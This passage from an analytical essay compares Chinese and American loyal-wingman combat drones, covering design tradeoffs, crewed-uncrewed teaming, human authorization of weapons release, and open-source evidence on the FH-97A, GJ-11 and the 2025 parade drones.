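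**Autonomy and coordination (自主与协同).** Suppose four drones each pick one of four enemy aircraft at random, without communicating. They have only about a 9 percent chance of covering all four, and on average more than one enemy aircraft is left unattacked. A better rule, such as taking the nearest target, may still send two drones after the same aircraft. Coordination solves this, but each drone then depends on messages from the others or on a plan agreed beforehand.

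**Distribution and concentration (分布与集中).** A designer can put the radar, the jammer and the missiles on three simple drones or on one complex one. If each drone, simple or complex, has an 80 percent chance of surviving, all three simple drones survive only 51 percent of the time. Adding a spare for each role raises the chance of keeping all three functions to about 88 percent. Spreading equipment across aircraft therefore makes a force harder to defeat only if it has spares, or if the simple drones are harder to find and hit. Wang cites DARPA's "mosaic warfare", a concept that relies on building a force from many replaceable pieces. The Chinese phrase could also refer to distributed and centralized command.

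The comparison with CCA is most direct on performance and cost (性能与成本). A more capable drone may survive longer, but a service can buy fewer of them. The United States has chosen to hold the price of the first CCA to a fraction of an F-35's and accept some loss of capability.

The phrase "high performance" in Wang's title suggests a different emphasis, as do two of Wang's earlier papers in the reference list. Both study how fighters behave at high angles of attack, when the nose points well above the direction of flight. One deals with an aircraft that has small wings near the nose and steers its engine exhaust. Such research matters much more for a drone that has to maneuver hard than for one that carries spare missiles in a straight line.

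Wang also cites four works on reliability, maintenance and support, including Wang's own book. These suggest that Wang counts more than the purchase price as cost, since a cheap drone that often breaks down may be a poor bargain. The title and references show Wang's interests but not how Wang balanced cost against other goals, so they don't establish that China's leading drone designers have rejected the American preference for cheaper aircraft.

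### When does the more expensive drone win?

The answer depends heavily on how long the war lasts. Suppose $1.2 billion buys either 50 drones at $24 million each, within the price range the Air Force had in mind, or 25 better ones at $48 million each. If the enemy shoots down 20 percent of the cheaper drones on each mission, each drone flies five missions on average, including the one on which it is lost, and the whole fleet flies an average of 250.

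If the more expensive drone's loss rate is 8 percent, each one flies 12.5 missions on average and the fleet flies about 312. That fleet flies more missions in total than the cheaper drones as long as its loss rate stays under 10 percent, half of theirs. On the first day, though, the fleet of cheaper drones puts twice as many aircraft in the air and, with two missiles each, carries 100 missiles instead of 50.

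A country has reason to prefer more drones to better ones if it expects a war to be decided in a few days, or if its factories can replace losses quickly. It has more reason to pay for performance if its drones must escort fighters repeatedly over months. None of the Chinese authors weighs these considerations in the open texts. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong justify better drones by the needs of the formation and do not discuss price.

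Other Chinese specialists want cheap drones for swarms. The engineers Zhang and Dong recommend a medium-sized, fixed-wing drone with folding wings as the standard aircraft for Chinese swarms. Crews would launch many of them one after another from containers. To make launches faster, Zhang and Dong want a clutch that connects the propeller to the piston engine once the drone has left the container, and electric motors that unfold the wings.

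Zhang and Dong studied American prices, but they compare their design with drones from other countries. Their table of nine drones includes Israel's Harpy and Harop, Iran's Shahed-136 and Taiwan's Jian Hsiang, but no American model. They put the Shahed's top speed at 185 kilometers an hour. At that speed, it would need almost five and a half hours to cover 1,000 kilometers, while a fighter flying at 900 kilometers an hour would need a little over one.

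A propeller drone of this kind could never fly as a wingman, so a military could follow Zhang and Dong's advice and still accept the case for high performance. In January 2026 Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming, of the National Defense University's College of Military Management, reported in *Science and Technology Daily* that experts expect low-cost and high-cost drones to "rise together". They were describing a worldwide trend and didn't say how China should divide its money.

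### Should the pilot be in command?

Putting a crewed aircraft in charge of the drones is the American choice with the most support in Chinese texts. The practical reason, according to the 2021 *PLA Daily* article, was that crewed aircraft and drones at the time coordinated mainly through the drones' control station, with one or even several levels of headquarters in between. Aircraft fighting side by side couldn't exchange information "face to face", and the delay made it hard to keep up with an air battle.

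In the most advanced form of teaming, one or more crewed aircraft lead several drones with different jobs. The pilot's aircraft combines the information, plans the mission and sends out orders, and it may also carry the drones and release them in flight. In the intermediate form, where the pilot controls only sensors and weapons, a single drone can serve several crewed aircraft in turn. *PLA Daily* describes one use of such a drone as a "flying ammunition depot", nearly the same idea as the American "missile truck".

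The Chinese authors CNA reviewed also favor teams that mix people and drones. They credit people with combat experience, intuition, initiative and the art of command, and drones with lower cost, freedom from fear, fewer environmental limits and the ability to get close to a target.

Cui and colleagues simulated a fight for control of the air and found that a mixed force of crewed aircraft and drones performed better than drones alone. They used agent-based modeling, in which each aircraft follows its own rules and the result emerges from how they interact. They report no figures in the abstract, and a result like this depends heavily on how capable the programmers made the drones, because adding a pilot would be bound to help drones that made poor decisions.

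China and the United States may each have decided to control drones directly from the cockpit because they had the same problem with distant control stations. *PLA Daily* was recommending this almost five years before the first report of an F-22 pilot controlling an FQ-44. But the levels of control that Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong use are a sign of foreign influence. Their three levels, from receiving a drone's data to controlling its movements, match the middle of the scale that Zhang Honghong and colleagues use, which probably came from NATO.

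Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong also warn that a higher level of control is not always better, and that nobody should team aircraft for the sake of teaming. In one example, a long-range reconnaissance drone finds targets for a missile or artillery unit on the ground. The unit needs to receive the drone's pictures directly to plan the strike and check the damage. If the unit also had to steer the drone or its camera, it would have less attention for its own job, and the pair might perform worse.

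Their other example concerns ground radar units and early-warning drones. Sending a drone's raw data straight to the radar crews would give them a second stream of information to interpret. They argue that it works better for the drone's control station to process the data and pass it to a joint air-defense center, which combines it with information from other sources. Both examples involve ground units, but the same reasoning could apply to a fighter pilot who is already busy in combat.

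### Giving the software more of the work

A pilot directly commanding four drones from the cockpit would have to do the work of several people while flying a fighter. Lv and colleagues note that operators on the ground control most drones today, and that some drones still need two or more operators.

Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong want much more software in both the crewed aircraft and the drone. They want the drone to hold formation and avoid threats by itself, and to carry out orders "relatively autonomously" within limits that include a starting state, a desired final state and constraints on what happens in between. For example, a pilot might tell a drone to move from the left of the formation to a point 30 kilometers ahead, stay below a certain altitude and keep its radar off, and the software would choose the route.

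They warn that a drone entirely dependent on control from the crewed aircraft would struggle to adapt to a complex, fast-changing battle. This is the closest they come to rejecting heavy dependence on links, though their concern here is not jamming. The warning is not a criticism of CCA, because American engineers have been trying to reduce the same dependence since Skyborg.

In the crewed aircraft, a decision aid would assess threats, predict how the situation will change, draft a plan and revise it as the fight develops. Another program would turn the commander's intent into orders the drones can follow and send each to the right aircraft. The software could take over some or even most of the fast, repetitive calculation, leaving the commander free for "high-level decisions and confirmation of key events".

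Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, two authors at an officers' academy, recommend as a model a foreign control system that lets one airborne mission commander manage several drones. When the mission reaches a key decision point, the system notifies the commander, who has to confirm. Zhao and Lü don't name the country that developed it, so this cannot safely count as advice to copy an American system.

Cui and colleagues give similar advice from an engineering perspective. Their suggestions cover decision aids for the pilot, the drone's own decision-making and the intelligence of the whole crewed-uncrewed system. Their institute specializes in automatic flight control, so it would presumably help build some of what they recommend.

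None of these open texts recommends that China copy the American use of modular airframes, separate contracts for software and aircraft, or early trials with front-line units. Wang cites a report on General Atomics' drones with a common core, and Guo and colleagues list modularity as a keyword, but neither goes as far as advising China to adopt it. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong come closest when they complain about mismatched standards. Their complaint could lead to shared interfaces like the American reference architecture, but they propose upgrading existing aircraft or developing new ones and don't discuss who should own the software standards.

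### Command by intervention

In "command by intervention", people set the machines' task, supervise from the rear and step in only when needed. The most advanced form of teaming that *PLA Daily* describes includes this arrangement, though the newspaper does not use the phrase. The rear station hands command to the pilot, then monitors the drones and takes control "when necessary" (必要时介入控制).

Two people then have different roles in controlling the same drone. Suppose a J-20 pilot orders a drone to attack an approaching aircraft. An officer at the rear station, who can see data from other radars, recognizes the aircraft as an airliner and takes control of the drone before it fires. The pilot is in the loop because the drone needs the order to attack. The officer is on the loop, in the usual American sense, because the attack would go ahead unless the officer stopped it.

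*PLA Daily* doesn't specify when intervention becomes necessary, or whether the pilot needs the rear station's consent before firing. In the intermediate form, the pilot can control the drone's weapons only with authorization, so someone higher in the chain of command must grant permission. The advanced form gives the pilot "command and control authority," but the newspaper doesn't say whether that includes permission to use every kind of weapon.

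Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong recommend confirmation, which is stricter than intervention. If the commander is busy or asleep, a drone that needs confirmation should wait, while one under command by intervention continues. One aircraft could use intervention for flying and sensors, and confirmation for missiles. The PLA's category of "human on the loop" works much like this.

American practice is similar. CCA software flies the aircraft, but the Air Force has promised not to let it use weapons autonomously. The service's portable ground station could also let a person supervise from the rear.

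### Who leads when drones are the main force?

The China Aerospace Studies Institute quotes a slogan about moving from 有人为主、无人为辅 ("crewed as primary, uncrewed as auxiliary") to the reverse. Uncrewed systems would then do most of the fighting, and people, or crewed aircraft, would support them. A drone that always remained a fighter's assistant would not fit that aim.

The aim has political support, at least in general terms. At the Communist Party's 20th congress in 2022, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Zhao and Su (2024) explained the advantages of such forces to Chinese sailors in an article for the navy's newspaper, translated as *Dominating the Battlefield*. Zhao Xiangang also gave the advice on balance in *PLA Daily*.

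With this phrase, Xi calls for faster development of a type of force, without requiring it to replace crewed aircraft or specifying who approves a strike. Zhao Xiangang's advice with Lü Cong is also much more moderate than the slogan. In their article, a person in a crewed aircraft still leads the formation, with the drone as a partner and an arm.

A force made up mostly of drones could still keep people in charge of weapons. For example, one J-20 pilot could lead eight drones and approve every missile launch. A single drone that chose its own targets would give a machine more control over lethal force, even if it flew with six crewed fighters.

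The original American plan of two CCA per crewed fighter would also have put more drones than fighters in such a formation. Chinese ambitions therefore differ from American practice less in the number of drones than in the role they might eventually have. American planners describe CCA as a way to make crewed aircraft more effective, while the Chinese slogan describes a future in which drones lead the fight and crewed aircraft support them. None of these texts departs from American practice on weapons release.

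The two questions could become harder to separate as the number of drones grows, because requests for approval would pile up. A commander could then add more human supervisors, approve groups of targets in advance, or let the drones decide. The slogan is compatible with all three options, so it doesn't show which one the PLA would choose.

### Is the advice about people or about aircraft?

The Chinese authors write mostly about aircraft and software. Zhang and Dong discuss wings, engines and launch boxes, while Cui and colleagues concentrate on decision software. One of Wang's three pairs of design goals, "autonomy and coordination", may touch on the human role, but the other two concern how to divide equipment among aircraft and what to pay for it.

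General surveys of teaming have the same emphasis. Zhang Honghong and colleagues list command decisions as only one of five key technologies. Lv and colleagues expect teams to become more intelligent, better at coping with complex environments, stronger against opponents, and safer. The last of these four trends could include control over weapons, but they describe it very broadly.

This balance partly reflects where the authors publish. An aeronautics journal is a more natural place for advice on airframes than for rules on opening fire. The most explicit advice on the human role comes from military academy authors in a military newspaper, so a search limited to engineering journals would have missed it.

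Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong give practical reasons for human confirmation. They want to reduce the commander's mental load and keep the formation from falling into disorder because one person has too much to do. They do not argue from the laws of war, moral responsibility or the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Better software could weaken a case based on the division of labor, because the machine might learn to handle the key events too, but it would not weaken a case based on responsibility.

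They also never define a "key event". Most readers would probably include launching a missile, but the term could equally mean a change of mission or the decision to enter defended airspace, after which the drones would fire without further approval.

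## Do China's own wingman drones follow this advice?

China's drones match the advice on performance better than the advice on control, but the dates suggest that their designers didn't get either from the articles. Feihong showed the first model in its FH-97 series in 2021, two years before Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong wrote that a wingman should fly nearly as well as a fighter. The drones in the September 2025 parade in Beijing were probably also in design before most of the advice appeared. Where the drones match the advice, the designers and authors probably had similar ideas.

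### The FH-97 series

Feihong, part of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), showed a mock-up of the FH-97 at the 2021 Zhuhai airshow. The drone had a weapons bay mainly for ground attack. According to Air Recognition, it can also carry a smaller drone, the FH-901, to strike moving targets.

The FH-97A followed in November 2022, with air intakes on its sides and a bay better suited to air combat. Defense Mirror's *China Unveils FH 97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone* describes a twin-engine aircraft meant to fly in close formation with crewed aircraft and supply them with information and firepower. Deng Shuai, the drone's chief designer, called it a sensor, an ammunition carrier and an "intelligent assistant for pilots". Two years later Feihong was still showing a display model, and NextGen Defense reported that several analysts expected China to need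 at least five years to deploy the drone at scale.

By December 2026 the FH-97A was flying. *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) describes photographs of it taking off from a runway, and others from Zhuhai that show air force markings on the fuselage. A single intake on top had replaced the side intakes, and the aircraft again looked much like the 2021 mock-up. Newdick could not establish why the design had changed, but suggests that Feihong may have wanted a more mature or cheaper one.

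Li Bo of CASC told China National Radio that the FH-97A flies high, at high subsonic speed, and maneuvers well. Crews can load its internal bay with air-to-air missiles or bombs, and can swap its radar, optical and electronic reconnaissance equipment. The payload is therefore modular, but Li Bo did not mention replaceable software, the kind of modularity the US Air Force has built CCA on.

The FH-97A is therefore close to the American idea of a wingman, and it does not meet Zhao and Lü's demand for near-fighter speed.

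### What the parade showed

Chinese announcers described four of the drones in the parade on September 3, 2025, as wingmen. They gave no designations, so *China accelerates air combat modernisation* (Kadidal 2025), an analysis for the defense publisher Janes, labels them CCA 1 to CCA 4. These labels are unrelated to the American program. All four drones have one engine and what looks like an internal weapons bay.

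| Janes label | Shape | Estimated size | Other visible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA 1 | Swept wings, canted tail fins, intake on top | Smaller than CCA 3 and CCA 4 | General layout of the American XQ-58A |
| CCA 2 | Diamond-shaped wings, canted tail fins, intake on top | Smaller than CCA 3 and CCA 4 | Intake set farther back than on CCA 1 |
| CCA 3 | No tail, wings with a kinked rear edge | Wingspan of almost 13 meters | Wings that appear to fold, but no tail hook for carrier landings |
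| CCA 4 | No tail, diamond-shaped wings | About 18 meters long, wingspan of 11.7 meters | Targeting sensor under the nose, laser warning sensors |

The announcers called the two tailless drones "unmanned air dominance planes". Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* estimates that the larger is the size of the J-10, a crewed Chinese fighter, and says its shape suggests supersonic flight. If so, it is much closer than the FH-97A to what Zhao and Lü asked for. But nobody has published a confirmed speed, turning limit or radar cross-section for it, so it can't be checked against the stricter figures that Zhan and colleagues proposed.

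China National Radio has since identified one of the smaller parade drones as the GJ-12. It says the drone's jobs are suppressing air defenses, helping to win control of the air, and providing close air support. The GJ-12 can carry guided weapons against aircraft and surface targets. It appears to be the V-tailed drone that Liang Rui (2026) described a few days earlier as a potential loyal wingman in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*. The PLA usually reveals designations late in development, so the name is a modest sign that the aircraft is nearing service.

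A light fighter concept shown at Zhuhai in December 2026 fits the advice on performance most literally. The state manufacturer AVIC has so far shown only models of its two versions, one with a cockpit and one without. *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) gives a top speed of Mach 1.5 and a ceiling of about 15,000 meters. The aircraft would carry about 600 kilograms of weapons internally and 3,400 externally. A pilot in the crewed version could lead several uncrewed ones, and would already know how fast they could climb and turn.

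China is developing some wingmen that appear cheap and others that appear expensive, and it can afford to do both while each type exists in small numbers. Production orders would show which advice the PLA prefers, but neither its orders nor the drones' prices are public.

### Did China copy American designs?

The case that the first FH-97 copied the XQ-58A is fairly strong. The XQ-58A first flew in 2019, and two years later Feihong displayed the FH-97, which had a similar fuselage, swept wings, canted tail fins and an intake on top. Inside Unmanned Systems calls the FH-97 and FH-97A "clearly imitations". The 2022 FH-97A, however, was modeled on the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia.

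Resemblance is limited evidence, because engineers with the same requirements tend to reach similar shapes. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator quoted by Liang Rui, explains some of the reasons for these shapes. An intake on top of the fuselage is harder for ground radar to detect and leaves room below for weapons. A V-shaped tail has fewer surfaces than a conventional one, while a drone with no tail is harder to control.

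Newdick also finds the FH-97 similar to General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew four years after Feihong showed its mock-up, but nobody concludes that General Atomics copied Feihong. Establishing copying would require stolen drawings, matching internal parts or testimony from the designers, and none of these accounts offers any. The current FH-97A also has two engines, unlike the XQ-58A, and appears larger.

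The claim does not hold for the whole Chinese effort. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the United States has no publicly known program for a fighter-sized combat drone like the tailless pair, or for a stealth attack drone like the GJ-11, a Chinese flying wing. The dual-mode fighter has no American equivalent in production either, but the idea has an American precedent. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese commentator, told *Global Times* that the United States had considered building crewed and uncrewed F-35s on one production line.

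China seems to have borrowed the loyal-wingman role largely from abroad, along with at least one airframe layout, and then designed types of aircraft for it that the Americans have not built.

None of this shows who decides when the drones fire. In AVIC's concept, nearly the same airframe could carry a pilot who fires the weapons or fly with no one aboard. The uncrewed version could require permission before each launch or select its own targets, and it would look the same either way. Even a drone's role can be hard to tell from its shape. Fu examined footage of another stealth drone at Zhuhai and could not tell whether it was a wingman, a reconnaissance aircraft or a practice target, because it looked like a wingman but had no visible weapons bay.

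FlightGlobal's *Inside the PLA’s push for collaborative combat aircraft* puts the real competition in the software, which no photograph of a parade can settle.

### What has flown, and what is in service

Before the parade, China's State Council Information Office described all the equipment to be displayed as "currently active main battle systems". Kadidal is more cautious, judging that the two tailless drones were probably prototypes in operational testing, possibly on the way to a first usable capability. Their serial numbers resemble those of a drone unit at Hotan air base in Xinjiang, a known test site. This suggests that a unit was trying the aircraft out, but it doesn't show that a combat unit had received any.

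Inside Unmanned Systems noted that the smaller pair looked less finished than the tailless drones, but could not rule out that even the tailless ones were elaborate mock-ups.

The public record is much better for the GJ-11, though it is primarily a strike aircraft. China first showed it in 2019. In November 2025 the air force released a film of it in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare fighter, and state media said it had entered service. A year later, state television reported the GJ-11's first strike with a live weapon, which hit on the first shot. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, adds that Beijing was advertising the drone's teamwork with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

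Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026) cites an estimate that the GJ-11 weighs more than 10 tons at takeoff. It also reports that the naval version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in late October 2026.

In the same article, the commentator Song Zhongping distinguishes drones that attack or scout under a crewed aircraft's control from wingmen that can accompany fighters into air combat. Song says air-combat wingmen need highly advanced AI and are "still under development and not yet a reality". Song is not a PLA spokesperson, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the government's August 2025 announcement, unless the parade drones were in service for simpler jobs.

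### Who flies the GJ-11?

State television described an arrangement quite different from the one Chinese authors recommend. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), operators control the GJ-11's entire flight from a command cabin and send instructions to manage its attitude (its pitch and bank). A training session typically lasts more than six hours. Zhao and Lü wanted software to take over this sort of fast, repetitive work.

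The crew can load the cabin onto a transport aircraft and move it to the front. That would shorten the radio link to the drone, but it is not control from a combat aircraft, which Lv and colleagues consider inevitable. Television reporters may also have exaggerated the manual part of the work, because they were presenting two skilled young operators and needed to show them doing something.

In the November 2025 film, however, radio exchanges between the aircraft suggested that a J-20 could direct the GJ-11 over a secure datalink, Asia Times reports. The PLA may control drones from the cabin on some missions and from the cockpit on others, or it may still be moving from one to the other.

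A December 3 column from 枢密院十号, a *Global Times* commentary account, comes closer than the technical papers to rejecting an American choice outright. Like Zhao and Lü, it bases its argument on workload, citing an American general's admission that pilots directing CCA drones face more information than they can handle. The column blames excessive American hopes for autonomy and the choice of single-seat fighters as command aircraft. It prefers the Chinese solution of having the second crew member of a J-20S or J-16 direct the drones.

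### What the Chinese have said about permission to fire

Feihong has made the most specific statement. According to Newdick, the company says the FH-97A can detect and engage targets on its own once a human operator "has authorized the action". That rules out a drone that starts an attack without any human authorization, but it is unclear what the operator has authorized.

The Pentagon would class the weapon as semi-autonomous if the operator approves a particular aircraft that the drone has found, but as autonomous if the operator authorizes an attack anywhere in an area and the drone picks the aircraft. A person has authorized "the action" in both cases. Feihong's wording puts authorization before detection, which fits permission for a whole area slightly better, but the word order of an English paraphrase is weak evidence. The wording also comes from a manufacturer's account of what the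 drone can do, not from a PLA rule on how to use it.

The reports on the GJ-11 are less explicit, though they describe people as more directly involved in the firing. The state broadcaster CCTV's Chinese-language report, *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026), credits the hit to the operators Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, working closely with their comrades. A person controlling the whole flight presumably also sent the command to release the weapon. The report doesn't say who approved the target or whether the operators needed a commander's permission.

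Other official descriptions don't address the subject. China National Radio credits the FH-97A with strong autonomy and the ability to fight alone or in a group, but doesn't mention permission to fire. *Global Times* attributes "autonomous collaboration" to the parade drones, which could mean only that they keep formation and share data. None of these accounts quotes a PLA officer on the rules for firing from a named wingman or contains an equivalent of the US Air Force's promise that CCA will not use weapons autonomously.

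Inside Unmanned Systems speculates that China may prove less restrictive than the United States about drones that kill without human direction. It cites no Chinese source, so this speculation is not evidence of Chinese policy.

### Is Chinese teaming still rudimentary?

In April 2025, Chen and Stewart found that the PLA had ambitious plans for teaming fighters with drones, but that its practice was rudimentary and unproven. According to Asia Times' summary of their review, PLA analysts worried about confused command and vulnerable datalinks, while centralized control and limited training restricted the drones' autonomy. Experiments still relied on basic coordination between fighters and drones.

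That August, a RAND report by Shanshan Mei reached a similar conclusion. PLA researchers had simulated a J-20 or J-16 leading up to sixteen drones against Taiwan's air defenses, but Mei considered this a study of doctrine more than a description of what units could do.

Later evidence has weakened the finding about aircraft. A GJ-11 has flown with fighters and hit a target with a live weapon, and the FH-97A has gone from display model to flight tests. The finding about teamwork is better supported. Song told the *South China Morning Post* that the formation in the 2025 film was still in a training phase, and according to public accounts of the live strike, a ground crew rather than a fighter pilot controlled the drone.

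Flying in formation is also a fairly easy test. A drone can hold its place beside a J-20 by following a preset route, even if it cannot respond when the pilot changes the plan. Stronger evidence would be a J-20 crew redirecting a drone in flight, assigning it a new target and having it attack while someone jammed the link. The PLA may have done this in private. The Americans have not publicly demonstrated the whole sequence either. They have shown an F-22 pilot controlling an FQ-44 and, separately, CCA drones firing missiles at digital targets.
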